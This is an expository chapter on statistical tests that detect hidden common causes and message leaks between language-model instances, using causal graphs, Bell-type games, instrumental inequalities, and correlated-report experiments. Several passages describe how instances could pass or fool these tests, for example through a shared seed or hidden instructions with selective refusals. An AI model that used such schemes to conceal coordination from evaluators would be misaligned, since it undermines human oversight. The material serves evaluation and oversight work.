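Analysts have the same problem when they try to hold a prompt fixed. A long text rarely occurs twice in a log, so they often replace it with an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that another program computes from the text. In *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, Thams and Lundborg (2026) worked out how much correlation remains when analysts hold the embedding fixed instead of the text.

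Let X be the text that both instances read and ψ the summary of it. The average output given the full text is E[Y_i | X], and the average given only the summary is E[Y_i | ψ]. The difference between them is the part of the average output that the summary misses:

D_i = E[Y_i | X] − E[Y_i | ψ]

Two quantities describe the missed parts. The partial R² of output i is the share of its remaining variance, after adjustment for the summary, that the full text would explain:

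R_i² = E[D_i²] / E[Var(Y_i | ψ)]

The other quantity, λ, is the correlation between D_1 and D_2. If the outputs are independent given the full text, the correlation that remains after adjusting for the summary has the size

ρ = |λ| √(R_1² R_2²)

What remains of each output after the adjustment is the sum of the sampling noise Y_i − E[Y_i | X] and the missed part D_i. Each instance's sampling noise is uncorrelated with the other's and with both missed parts. The covariance is therefore the average of D_1 D_2, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the formula.

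In the example with the noisy label, the version corresponds to the full text and the label to the summary. The label also depends on a chance error, but that error doesn't affect the outputs, so it can be counted as part of X, which makes the label a function of X. Given the label, the yes-probability has variance 0.0576 and each answer has variance 0.1476, so both partial R² values are 0.39. The two calls use the same version, so their missed parts are identical and λ is 1. The formula gives 1 × √(0.39 × 0.39) = 0.39, as before.

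A summary of the text can leave the two outputs correlated if it misses a feature that affects both. If it instead misses two unrelated features, one affecting only the first output and the other only the second, λ is zero and no correlation remains.

Thams and Lundborg tested this on a language model in a case where they knew the right answer. For each of 3,000 posts from online discussion groups, they had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write two texts in separate calls. One was a reader's comment in the voice of a randomly assigned persona, and the other was a newsletter summary. Both calls used the same fixed weights and saw the same post but shared nothing else, so the texts were independent given the post. They scored how positive each text was.

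Across posts, the two scores had a correlation of 0.516, as expected, since a cheerful post tends to produce a cheerful comment and a cheerful summary. Adjusting for an embedding of the post should have brought the correlation to zero, but it fell only to 0.215 with one standard embedding program and to 0.232 with another. Embeddings made from Qwen's internal activations left a correlation of about the same size, and the usual test rejected independence with every embedding tried. An analyst who didn't know how the texts were produced would have wrongly concluded that one call had influenced the other or that the two had shared a seed.

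The failure of the model's own activations is surprising, because those numbers determine what the model writes. Thams and Lundborg offer two possible explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. One is that they averaged the activations over all the words of the prompt, which discards detail the model could use. The other is that the activations contain the information, but 3,000 posts are too few to learn how it relates to the scores.

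The formula can also be checked directly, because a language model, unlike most subjects of study, can be run on the same task again. Qwen wrote 20 more comments and 20 more summaries for every post. Across posts, the covariance between the scores of two separate comments on the same post equals the variance of the average comment score. Similar comparisons give both R² values and λ, the correlation between the missed parts. λ was 0.64 to 0.72, and the correlation the formula predicted was within 0.006 of the average measured one for every embedding.

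Repeated runs also let an analyst check, without a summary, whether outputs produced together are more strongly correlated than outputs produced on separate occasions from the same prompts. Fortuna and Bertalanič made a similar comparison between real teams of instances and simulated ones.

If no one can repeat the runs, an analyst can instead state in advance how much the summary might miss. In an example from Thams and Lundborg, the analyst assumes that predictions from the embedding have a mean squared error at most 10% larger than the best predictions from the text itself. Each R² is then at most 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.091, and so is the correlation that using the embedding can produce by itself. She measures a correlation of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02. An ordinary test for dependence gives a p-value below one in 100 million, but allowing for the correlation that the embedding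 could produce raises it to about 0.07. The data can't confirm the assumed limit, and the results depend heavily on it. In the Qwen experiment, setting the limit to half the true value led to false alarms almost as often as the ordinary test, while setting it to the true value meant that the test found only the strongest dependence.

### Why no test works in general

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can solve the problem without further assumptions when the variable held fixed is continuous, as the numbers in an embedding are. Suppose a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which two variables are independent given the third. Then it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever form the dependence takes and however large the sample,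 so it does no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

Suppose an analyst has a thousand different documents. For each, one instance has classified the tone as friendly or not, and another has classified the argument as sound or not. Any pattern of answers could have come from a model at temperature zero. Each answer would then be a constant given the document, and constants are independent. Because no document occurs twice, the data cannot rule this out.

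If the variable held fixed has only two values, the problem disappears, because we can test for ordinary independence within each value. Ordinary independence is much easier to test, for example by shuffling the answers, as Khalaf and colleagues did.

Shah and Peters also note that the hypothesis becomes testable if we know how one variable is distributed given the one held fixed. In most subjects we don't know this, but anyone who has a model's weights can compute its output probabilities for any prompt, or sample from them. The theorem is therefore a much less serious obstacle for someone who can still run the model than for someone who has only an old log.

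To use the generalised covariance measure, the analyst predicts each of the two outputs from the variable held fixed, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case, and checks whether the average product is far from zero. This works if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of cases, n, grows. The analyst has to judge whether that assumption is plausible for the subject being studied.

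The measure can also miss dependence that cancels out across prompts. Suppose a model outputs yes to every prompt with probability 0.5. On half of the prompts, two instances use the same random number U, and on the other half, one uses U and the other uses 1 − U. Their answers always match on the first half and never match on the second. The average product is zero, even though one answer determines the other on every prompt.

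### Working backwards from independences

An observer who doesn't know the causal graph can try to infer it from the independences in a log. This requires assuming faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the graph. This assumption rules out coincidences such as mirrored random numbers that exactly cancel the effect of a shared prompt.

The inferred graph is usually a maximal ancestral graph. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *A Transformational Characterization of Markov Equivalence for Directed Acyclic Graphs*, explain how to construct one from a full graph. The construction joins two recorded variables if no set of other recorded variables separates them. It then puts an arrowhead at a variable's end of the edge if that variable doesn't causally influence the other, directly or indirectly. A two-headed arrow therefore means that neither variable influences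 the other.

For example, suppose two instances run on the same version of a model, and the log records their questions and answers but not the version. Each instance independently receives an easy or a hard question with equal probability. As in an earlier example, the lenient version answers yes to an easy question with probability 0.9 and to a hard one with probability 0.7. For the strict version, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1.

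The second answer is yes half the time whether the first question is easy or hard, so the two are independent. But among pairs in which the first instance said yes, the second says yes with probability 0.65 if the first question was easy and 0.725 if it was hard, because a yes to a hard question is stronger evidence for the lenient version.

This pattern is enough to work out the graph. The first question is connected with the first answer, and the first answer with the second. If the first answer weren't a collider on this path, the path would be open with nothing fixed, and the first question and second answer would be dependent, which they aren't. So the connection between the answers must have an arrowhead at the first answer. By the same argument from the second question, it must also have one at the second answer. Neither answer influenced the other, so they must have a hidden common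 cause, provided no one has filtered the pairs.

If the second instance had read the first one's answer, and the log recorded the model version, the pattern in the log would be different. The first question would help predict the second answer, but it would stop helping once we held the first answer fixed.

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) is an algorithm that carries out such reasoning for larger sets of variables. Several maximal ancestral graphs can have the same separations, so FCI returns only what those graphs have in common.

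The graph is X_1 → Y_1 ↔ Y_2 ← X_2 whether the unrecorded variable is the model version, the system prompt or the seed (if it is the system prompt, X_1 and X_2 are the users' messages instead of the complete prompts). The independences in a log therefore show that some hidden cause exists, but not which one.

A one-headed arrow can also mislead. Suppose the second instance reads the first answer and both run on the same unrecorded version. The projection then has two arrows between the outputs, Y_1 → Y_2 and Y_1 ↔ Y_2. A maximal ancestral graph allows only one arrow between two variables, so it keeps Y_1 → Y_2 and no longer shows the hidden cause. It also has an arrow from the first question to the second answer, even though the second instance never saw that question, because no recorded variable separates the two. With nothing fixed, the question affects the second answer through the first,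 and fixing the first answer opens the path through the hidden version. *Latent-free equivalent mDAGs* (2022) confirms that this kind of graph has the same m-separations as the original, so it loses only information that independences couldn't supply.

### A trace that independence tests miss

Hidden causes can produce patterns in the data other than independences. Suppose an instance answers a question X_1, and a program uses the question and the answer to write a new prompt X_2. A second instance of the same unrecorded version answers X_2. No set of recorded variables separates any two of the four variables (the two prompts and the two answers). Richardson and colleagues show that for a graph of this form, FCI returns a graph with every pair joined and no arrowheads determined, so the observer learns nothing from it.

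The data must still satisfy a restriction. With the versions and questions from the last example, suppose the program sometimes writes a certain prompt X_2 in all four of the cases below. The lenient version answers yes to that prompt with probability 0.8, and the strict version does so with probability 0.2.

| First question | First answer | Probability of that answer | Probability that the second answer is yes |
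| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Easy | No | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| Hard | Yes | 0.4 | 0.725 |
| Hard | No | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The last column is different in every row. But weight it by the column before it, and the easy question gives 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.5, while the hard one gives 0.4 × 0.725 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.5. In general, the sum

Σ P(y_1 | x_1) P(y_2 | x_1, y_1, x_2), taken over y_1

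doesn't depend on x_1. It equals the probability of the second answer if someone had simply handed the second instance X_2, whatever had happened before. If the second instance had seen the first question by some other route, the two averages would usually differ. An observer could therefore detect a leak between the instances without knowing which version was running.

Researchers call this a Verma constraint. Richardson and colleagues define a class of models, the nested Markov models, that includes all such constraints, and they report that earlier work used some of them to test for particular arrows. There is no complete theory of which graphs imply the same constraints. Richardson and colleagues left this for future work in 2017, and *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) still describes the question as open. Nested Markov models also do not capture some inequality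 constraints.

### What exchangeable data add

Methods such as FCI usually treat the rows of a log as independent draws from one distribution. Outputs of an unknown model are exchangeable instead, and the dependence between rows carries information of its own. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, extended de Finetti's theorem to sequences of pairs, such as a prompt X_n and an output Y_n, each with two possible values. (They also give versions for more variables and more values.)

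The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the infinite sequence of pairs is exchangeable. The second is that, once we know the prompts of the first n outputs, the next prompt gives no further information about those outputs. Then there are two random quantities θ and ψ, independent of each other, such that

P(x_1, y_1, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ Π p(y_n | x_n, ψ) p(x_n | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

where the product runs over the N pairs. For instances of one model, θ describes the mixture of prompts that a task produces, and ψ contains the probability of a yes for each prompt, which the weights determine. The second condition holds if the weights have no influence on the prompts. It can fail in long conversations, where each prompt contains the model's earlier replies.

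In the graph, hiding θ and ψ puts a two-headed arrow between any two prompts and another between any two outputs. The direction of causation within a pair can then be identified from conditional independences across pairs. In independent draws from a single distribution, neither X → Y nor Y → X implies any independence between X and Y. In exchangeable data, X → Y implies that X_1 is independent of Y_2 given X_2, and Y → X implies that X_1 is independent of Y_2 given Y_1. Guo and colleagues simulated up to 4,000 environments, each with its own θ and ψ and only two pairs. With enough environments, their method found the right direction almost every time.

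This result is of little use for language models, because we already know that prompts influence outputs and not the reverse, but its conditions are more instructive. The data have to come from many environments, such as many services with different versions and users. If all the data come from one known model, ψ is constant, so the outputs have independences that the graph doesn't show, and faithfulness fails. Guo and colleagues also say that their method can't tell apart the graphs in which some hidden cause influences both members of a pair. A hidden setting that affected both what users ask and how the model answers would be such a cause.

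In *Do Finetti*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that no such cause exists and study what happens when someone deliberately sets one of the variables. If the data are exchangeable, the prediction should take other rows into account. In the example with easy and hard questions, someone who doesn't know the version and chooses to ask an easy question should expect a yes with probability 0.6. If she has seen another instance of the same version answer yes to a hard question, that probability rises to 0.825.

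### Deterministic outputs

At temperature zero, faithfulness can fail completely. Suppose a known model always says yes to one prompt and no to another, and a coin toss decides which prompt two instances both receive. Any one of the prompt and the two answers then determines the other two. Conditioning on the second answer makes the prompt and the first answer constant, and therefore independent. The same is true of every pair given the remaining variable. The rule for maximal ancestral graphs joins two variables only if no set of the other variables makes them independent, so an analyst who applied it to these independences would draw no connections among the three variables, even though they are perfectly correlated.

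Determinism can also cause a projection to leave out an independence. Suppose the company changes versions at midnight on a published date and the log records the time of each call. The time then determines the version, so conditioning on the time and either complete prompt makes the outputs independent, provided the random numbers are separate. The projection still has Y_1 ↔ Y_2, because it is built from the arrows alone. The independence follows from D-separation, with a capital D, applied to the full graph.

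Adjusting for an imperfect record leaves a stronger correlation at temperature zero. With no sampling noise, the full text explains all the variance that remains after adjusting for a summary, so each partial R² is 1 (unless the summary already determines the output) and the remaining correlation is |λ|. In the example with the noisy label, the lenient version now always answers yes and the strict one always answers no. If the label is right 90% of the time, then given the label "lenient", both instances answer yes with probability 0.9 and both answer no with probability 0.1. Adjusting for the label reduces the covariance from 0.25 to 0.09, but the correlation stays at 1 because whenever the label is wrong, it is wrong for both instances.

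## Can the outputs alone reveal which causes they share?

Suppose an observer has only a table in which each row lists what several instances output in one round. She doesn't know the prompts, model version or seeds. If the table is long enough, she knows the joint distribution of the outputs almost exactly, and she wants to infer from it which causes the outputs share.

In general, the outputs alone can't reveal which causes they share. *Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Fritz, 2012) proves that if a single hidden cause reaches every output, any joint distribution is possible. To produce a given distribution, the hidden cause can be a complete list of answers, one per instance, drawn from that distribution, and each instance outputs its own entry.

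For the two debaters who always vote for opposite sides, the list is yes–no or no–yes with equal probability. A shared yes-probability of de Finetti's kind could not produce those votes, but a hidden cause that treats the two instances differently can. For two instances that answer independently, the list contains the results of two separate coin tosses. So neither perfect disagreement nor complete independence rules out a common cause.

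The outputs don't show whether the list was part of a system prompt, resulted from a shared seed, or came from several causes together. Steudel and Ay (2010), in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors*, add that a causal graph that fits the data will still fit with more causes and arrows, as long as the arrows don't form a loop. Data of this kind can therefore establish a minimum for what the instances share, but not a maximum.

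A hypothesis about the causes is testable only if it rules out some possible data. Some missing arrows in a causal graph imply independences, which can be found using m-separation. The hypotheses below imply either no independences among the recorded variables or too few for a full test, but they still limit how strongly the outputs can depend on each other.

### Causes that reach only two of three instances

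Suppose three instances, A, B and C, assess the same company. A and B read one document, B and C read another, and A and C read a third. Three people who had no contact wrote the documents. Every round uses new documents and the same known model, and each instance has its own random numbers. Could all three instances agree in every round, answering yes in half of the rounds and no in the other half?

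Every two of the outputs have a common cause, so the graph implies no independence among them. Fritz rules out the identical answers by measuring information instead. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A's answer in bits, which is 1 for a fair yes-or-no answer, and I(A:B) is the mutual information between two answers. If only pairs of instances share causes, then

I(A:B) + I(A:C) ≤ H(A)

To see why, consider that A and B are connected only through the document they both read, so A's answer can't give more information about B's answer than about that document. The same is true of C's answer and the document A and C both read. Because the two documents are independent, the information A's answer gives about each of them adds up to at most the information it gives about both together. That total can't exceed H(A), because an answer can't give more information than its own entropy.

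With three identical fair answers, each mutual information is 1 bit, so the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. This violates the inequality, so some cause must reach all three instances. Fritz calls the inequality's restriction monogamy. If each document is shared by only two instances and A always matches C, then A's answer can't depend on the document it shares with B, so it is independent of B's answer.

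The test can work even when the answers don't match perfectly. If A, B and C each answer yes half the time, the inequality fails once A matches each of the others in more than about 89% of rounds. *Theory-independent limits on correlations from generalised Bayesian networks* shows that pairwise causes cannot produce three identical fair bits, even if the sources are quantum systems.

Steudel and Ay had already found a weaker inequality that covers any number of outputs. If the separate entropies of the outputs add up to more than c times their joint entropy, then at least c + 1 of the outputs have a common cause. For example, three fair answers with a joint entropy below 1.5 bits must have a cause common to all three. Steudel and Ay also give a lower limit on the entropy of the shared causes. If ten instances always give the same fair answer, the causes that reach all ten must have an entropy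 of at least 1 bit. Fritz's inequality detects strictly more cases for three outputs, but Fritz didn't know how to extend it to larger groups.

Steudel and Ay point out that the common cause may be one of the outputs. If B and C both read A's answer and repeat it, the three answers are identical without any hidden cause. The inequality therefore reveals a hidden cause only if the instances can't read one another. The weights can also be the common cause. If the rounds come from many unknown model versions, and the three instances in a round always run on the same version, the test may detect only that shared version.

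Three outputs can be strongly dependent without a cause common to all three. Steudel and Ay describe three hidden fair coins, one for each pair of outputs, with values 1 and −1. Each output is the product of the two coins it depends on. The product of all three outputs is then always 1, because each coin appears in it twice, so any two outputs determine the third. If 1 means yes and −1 means no, the same distribution arises when two instances answer by tossing fair coins and a third reads both answers and says yes only if they match. The outputs alone therefore can't show whether the three instances never communicated or one of them read the other two's answers.

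### Random prompts and a matching game

An evaluator often can't see what two instances share, but she can choose their prompts. Suppose that in every round she tosses a separate coin for each instance to decide whether to send it prompt 0 or prompt 1. Each instance sees only its own prompt, but the two may share anything else, including weights, instructions and a seed. Physicists call this a Bell scenario, after John Bell, who studied such experiments in 1964.

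Let λ stand for everything the instances share, together with each one's own random numbers. Once λ is fixed, so is the answer each instance would give to each prompt. Count yes as 1 and no as −1, write A_0 and A_1 for the first instance's answers to the two prompts, and B_0 and B_1 for the second's. Now consider

S = A_0 B_0 + A_0 B_1 + A_1 B_0 − A_1 B_1 = A_0 (B_0 + B_1) + A_1 (B_0 − B_1)

If B_0 and B_1 are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. So S is always 2 or −2, and its average over all values of λ lies between −2 and 2.

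The evaluator never sees all four products in one round, because each instance answers only one prompt. But the coin tosses have nothing to do with λ, so the rounds with any given pair of prompts are a fair sample of all rounds. If E_xy is the average product of the answers when the prompts are x and y, then

|E_00 + E_01 + E_10 − E_11| ≤ 2

This is the CHSH inequality, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt.

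The same limit can be expressed as a limit on how often the two instances win a simple game. They win a round if their answers match, except when both received prompt 1, in which case they win if their answers differ. Two answers match with probability (1 + E_xy)/2, so the chance of winning is 1/2 plus one eighth of the sum in the inequality. If the sum is at most 2, the chance of winning is at most 3/4. *Device-independent Randomness Amplification and Privatization* (2017) gives both limits.

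Two instances that always say yes reach 75%, since they lose only when both receive prompt 1. *Quantum Information Processing* (2020) notes that this is the best of the 16 possible fixed strategies. Shared random numbers don't help, because a random strategy picks one of the fixed strategies in each round, so its average score can't exceed the best fixed strategy's score.

So two instances with the same weights, the same seed and a plan worked out in advance still can't win more than 75% of the time in the long run. Entangled quantum particles would allow about 85%, according to *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, but ordinary computers don't use them. If the instances do win more than 75% of the time in the long run, either one received information about the other's prompt or the prompts weren't independent of what the instances shared.

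The game can reveal messages between instances that tests of independence would miss. Suppose the instances share a random answer r, and the second has read the first one's prompt. The first outputs r. The second also outputs r, unless both prompts are 1, in which case it outputs the opposite. They win every round, yet each says yes half the time whatever the two prompts are, so neither answer alone depends on the other instance's prompt. Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz (2016), in *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, use this distribution as an example of one that has every independence the graph implies but is still incompatible with the graph.

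The prompts must also be independent of the common cause. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) calls this requirement "freedom of choice" and explains that it can be weakened but not dropped. An evaluator might violate it by accident, for example by generating both the prompts and the sampler's random numbers from one seed. The instances could then, in principle, win every round without exchanging any message, because the seed would determine both the prompts and the answers.

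Discarding rounds can have the same effect. Suppose two instances share a hidden instruction that specifies, at random, one of two possible prompts for each instance, along with answers that win for that pair of prompts. An instance refuses to answer if it receives the other prompt. An evaluator who drops every round with a refusal keeps a quarter of the rounds, and the instances win all of those. This is the selection effect described earlier, since a refusal depends on both the prompt and the hidden instruction.

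With 1,000 rounds, the standard error of a 75% win rate is about 1.4 percentage points, so a rate of 80% would be hard to attribute to chance. A rate below 75% is only weak evidence that the instances cannot read each other's prompts, because they may be able to read them but not use them, particularly if nobody told them the rules of the game. The test also cannot detect ordinary common causes, however strong.

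### When the second instance sees only the first one's output

In a pipeline, one instance's output is another's input. Suppose an evaluator picks the first instance's prompt, Z, at random. The first instance outputs X, and a program passes only X to the second instance, which outputs Y. X and Y may both also depend on a hidden cause U, such as an unrecorded model version or seed.

Fixing X can connect Z with Y through the hidden cause U, as in the earlier example with an unrecorded version, so such a connection doesn't prove that the first prompt leaked to the second instance. Pearl (2013) shows in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper from the 1990s, that U can explain only a limited amount of this connection.

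Suppose the first output is "approve" or "reject", and the second is yes or no. For any fixed value of U, the second instance has one fixed response to "approve". If that response is yes, this value of U can never produce "approve" followed by no, whichever prompt the first instance received. So the values of U that give approve–yes under one prompt and those that give approve–no under the other don't overlap, and their probabilities add up to at most 1:

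P(approve, yes | Z = 0) + P(approve, no | Z = 1) ≤ 1

Swapping the answers or the prompts gives similar limits. Pearl's general form, the instrumental inequality, says that for every value x of the first output,

Σ max P(x, y | z) ≤ 1

where the maximum is over the first prompts z and the sum is over the second outputs y. (The name comes from economics, where an instrument is a variable that influences a second variable but affects a third only through the second.)

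For example, let Z select one of two contracts, and suppose the first instance approves either one with probability 0.9. After an approval, the second instance answers yes 80% of the time if the contract was the first and 20% of the time if it was the second. The two probabilities in the inequality are both 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which add up to 1.44. A hidden version or seed cannot produce this result by itself. Either the second instance received information about the contract by another route, or the choice of contract was connected with the hidden cause. If the evaluator picked the contract at random, only the first explanation is possible.

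Pearl notes that the inequality resembles Bell's because both describe correlations too strong for hidden common causes to explain. In Pearl's main example, a medical trial, Z is the treatment doctors assign, X is the treatment the patient actually takes, and Y is the result. A violation would show, for instance, that the assignment affected patients other than through the treatment they took.

The inequality fails to detect many leaks. If the first instance approved each contract with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the sum would be 0.96, and the test would miss the same leak. A violation requires some output x whose probabilities under two different prompts add up to more than 1, and a long text almost never has such a high probability. The test is therefore useful mainly when the first output is a short verdict. The second instance must also receive only that verdict. If it reads a full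 review but the analyst records only the verdict, it can learn about the contract from the rest of the review.

Pearl conjectured that a hidden cause could explain any pattern when first outputs are on a continuous scale, and Bonet (2013) proved in *Instrumentality Tests Revisited* that no test exists in that case. Even for discrete outputs, data can satisfy the inequality without having come from such a pipeline. According to Pearl, this can't happen when X has only two values.

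### Testing a graph by copying parts of it

Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz give a general method, which they call inflation, that avoids the slow work of deriving a separate inequality for every causal graph. It assumes the hypothesis under test and adds imaginary copies of some of the causes and outputs, which work in the same way as the originals. Some groups of copies must then have the same joint distribution as the original outputs, and copies without a common cause must be independent. If no distribution meets all these conditions, the hypothesis is false.

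We can add a copy of A, called A′, to the three instances that share documents only in pairs. A′ reads the document that A shares with C, but reads a new document in place of the one A shares with B. A′ is then related to C exactly as A is, but shares no document with B.

Now suppose A and B each match C in 82% of rounds, and each of the three outputs is yes half the time. A′ must also match C in 82% of rounds. A′ and B then each differ from C in 18% of rounds, so they can differ from each other in at most 36% and must match in at least 64%. But A′ and B share no cause, and two independent fair answers match in only 50% of rounds, so the hypothesis is false.

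The table compares the two tests in the two-prompt example, where a fair coin picks one prompt for all three instances. Fritz's entropy inequality doesn't detect the shared prompt there, because the two mutual informations add up to only 0.64 bits.

| Yes-probability under each prompt | Two instances match | I(A:B) + I(A:C); above 1 bit is impossible | Lowest possible match between A′ and B; above 50% is impossible |
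| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 98% | 1.72 | 96% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% | 0.64 | 64% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 58% | 0.04 | 16% |

In the last row, neither test rejects the hypothesis of pairwise causes, although all three instances receive the same prompt, as in the other rows.

Physicists usually have to imagine the copies, but with language models, anyone who controls the documents can produce the copies by running a fourth instance on one old document and one new one. If only pairs of instances share causes, A′ and B should match no more often than chance.

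Wolfe and colleagues also apply inflation to a case that no entropy inequality can detect. In every round, exactly one of three instances, A, B and C, answers yes, and each is equally likely to be that one. To test whether pairwise causes could produce this, they add copies A′, B′ and C′ that share no causes with one another. A′ is related to C as A is, B′ to A as B is, and C′ to B as C is. Each copy answers yes a third of the time, independently of the others, so all three do in 1 round out of 27. Two related instances never both answer yes, so in those rounds A, B and C must all answer no. But one of them always answers yes, so pairwise causes can't produce this pattern.

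Three instances that share information only in pairs can't ensure that exactly one of them says yes in every round while giving each an equal chance of being the one. If someone chooses that instance in advance, exactly one says yes, but it is the same one every time. Choosing it at random in each round would require a cause that reaches all three.

Inflation reproduces Bell's and Pearl's inequalities as special cases. Wolfe and colleagues show how to generate inequalities for other graphs automatically, but in the 2018 version of their paper they didn't know whether these were enough to detect every false hypothesis. They also report work by Henson, Lal and Pusey suggesting that independence tests miss something in a larger share of graphs as the number of variables grows. Such tests will therefore probably leave more of the structure untested in a large system of instances.

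### Copied reports and independent ones

The tests above use frequencies from many rounds. A person who asks several instances one question has only a single set of reports, and wants to know how strongly their agreement supports the answer. Marc Bara studies this problem in the preprint *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026). The name refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network pretends to be many. Bara uses it for reports that seem to add support but add no information about the question, given the reports already at hand.

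Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and a report is correct with probability 0.7. Two reports both say yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability that the answer is yes remains 0.7. If each report rests on its own evidence, the probability is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

The reports are identical in the two cases. Bara's theorem states that no rule based only on the reports, even if their accuracy is known, can give the right probability in both. Any single number is off by at least half the gap between the two right probabilities, about 0.072, in one of the cases. Choosing the number at random doesn't help on average.

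The proof rests on little more than the fact that one number can't equal two different numbers, and the theorem covers only a single pair of reports. A long record would distinguish copies from independent reports, because copies always agree, whereas independent reports with 70% accuracy disagree on 42% of questions. But when the dependence is only partial, a record reveals its strength but not whether it came from a shared document, a mistake the model tends to make, or a message.

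It would also be wrong to count all the reports from one source as a single report. Bara points out that several readings can extract more from a document than one, though never more than it contains. Suppose a document's figure differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reading adds an error with variance ν². If the errors of any two readings have correlation γ, the average of m readings has an error variance of

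σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m

Only the last term shrinks as m grows. When γ is zero, enough readings remove the reading error and leave only the document's own error, but when γ is positive, part of the reading error also remains. The effective number of answers follows from the same formula.

### An experiment with fictional companies

Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. Each call gave the model a short memo about a company's revenue in one quarter. The memo stated the revenue of one segment directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to combine them to estimate the total. The true revenue varied around 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and the total implied by a memo differed from it with a standard deviation of 50. The companies were fictional so that the model couldn't know the answers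 from its training. When it had to guess from a company's name alone, its errors were about five times as large as the errors from always guessing the same typical value.

For each of 300 companies, Bara combined between 1 and 32 reports on one memo into a revenue estimate with a 95% interval. Coverage, the share of companies whose true revenue lay inside the interval, should be about 0.95. When the method treated the reports as independent, coverage fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32.

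The intervals shrank much faster than the errors. In the data Bara used to set up the method, a single report had an error variance of about 7,718. If the reports were independent, the average of 32 would have an error variance of about 241, but the measured variance was 7,510. The standard deviation of the real errors was therefore more than five times what the method assumed.

With 16 reports on a single memo, coverage was 0.400. The same method had coverage of 0.927 with one report on each of 16 memos about the same company, when the memos' errors were independent. The number of reports therefore doesn't explain the low coverage in the first case.

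Recording which memo each report came from removed most of the overconfidence. A method that used these records and assumed independent reading errors had coverage between 0.850 and 0.940 for 1 to 32 reports on one memo. Coverage still fell short because the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. On 100 separate companies, Bara estimated the correlation between the errors of repeated readings at 0.719. With that correlation, the formula gives an error variance only about 18% lower for 32 readings than for one. Including the correlation in the method brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953.

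Bara labels that last result exploratory. The more detailed formula was already part of the theory, but Bara tested it only after the simpler one had failed, though the estimate of 0.719 came from separate data. Like the intraclass correlation in the Fermi study, the correlation is taken over memos and doesn't mean that one reading influenced another. Nearly all the results come from a single model, so they can't show how much of the shared error is specific to that model and how much comes from memos that other models would misread too.

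### Can the wording reveal a common source?

If nobody has recorded the sources, reports from the same source might still be recognisable by their similarity. Bara tested this with sets of four reports on 200 companies. The reports in each set came either from one memo or from four independent ones. Separately, Bara replaced the explanation in each report with a standard text, worded either similarly or dissimilarly within the set, and left the estimate unchanged. A program then compared the explanations by their embeddings and sorted them into groups meant to correspond to sources.

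Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one memo to four changed it by only 0.040, which was within the range expected by chance. Bara also tried every possible cutoff for how similar two explanations had to be to count as having one source. At every cutoff, the program either grouped together at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

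This test was deliberately hard. The standard texts described the task in general terms and contained no details from the memo, so the program had almost nothing to identify the source by. Ordinary reports that repeat a source's figures or mistakes might be easier to match. The experiment shows that wording can mislead this method badly, but not how often that happens in practice.

A single author did the whole study, using synthetic documents of one type. Reports on real documents may have larger or smaller shared errors, so 0.719 shouldn't be applied to other tasks. The collapse in coverage is less specific to this setting, because it follows from the variance formula whenever a method treats strongly correlated reports as independent.

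Bara also discusses the limits of source records. Someone who benefits from appearing independent may falsify these records. Two documents with different recorded authors may both rest on a press release that no one recorded. The model's weights can also be an unrecorded source, since an instance asked only to paraphrase a report may correct or extend it with something it learned in training.

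## When is an instance's own choice evidence about another's?

Someone who sees one instance's answer can often use it to predict another's. An instance that must act before seeing any other answer might try to use its own choice the same way, as Gemini often seemed to do in the participation experiments.

Suppose two instances of one model receive the same prompt and decide, once and without communicating, whether to help each other. Helping costs the helper c points and gives the other instance b points, where b is greater than c. The first instance's score is then:

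| | Second instance helps | Second instance doesn't help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First instance helps | b − c | −c |
| First instance doesn't help | b | 0 |

The first instance scores c more by not helping, whatever the second does. But both score more if both help than if neither does. A game with these features is a prisoner's dilemma, and when the players are copies of each other it is a twin prisoner's dilemma. Helping is usually called cooperating, and not helping is called defecting.

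### What three decision theories recommend

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two people who know they reason alike and choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating therefore costs a player $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000.

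Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about. One player's act has no influence on the other's choice s, so the theory uses the same probability P(s) for every act a:

value of a = Σ P(s) u(a, s), summing over the other player's choices

Here u(a, s) is the payoff. Defecting yields $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever P(s) is. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defends defecting however alike the players are, even if they are certain to choose alike. He argues that neither player's choice affects the other's, so each is better off defecting.

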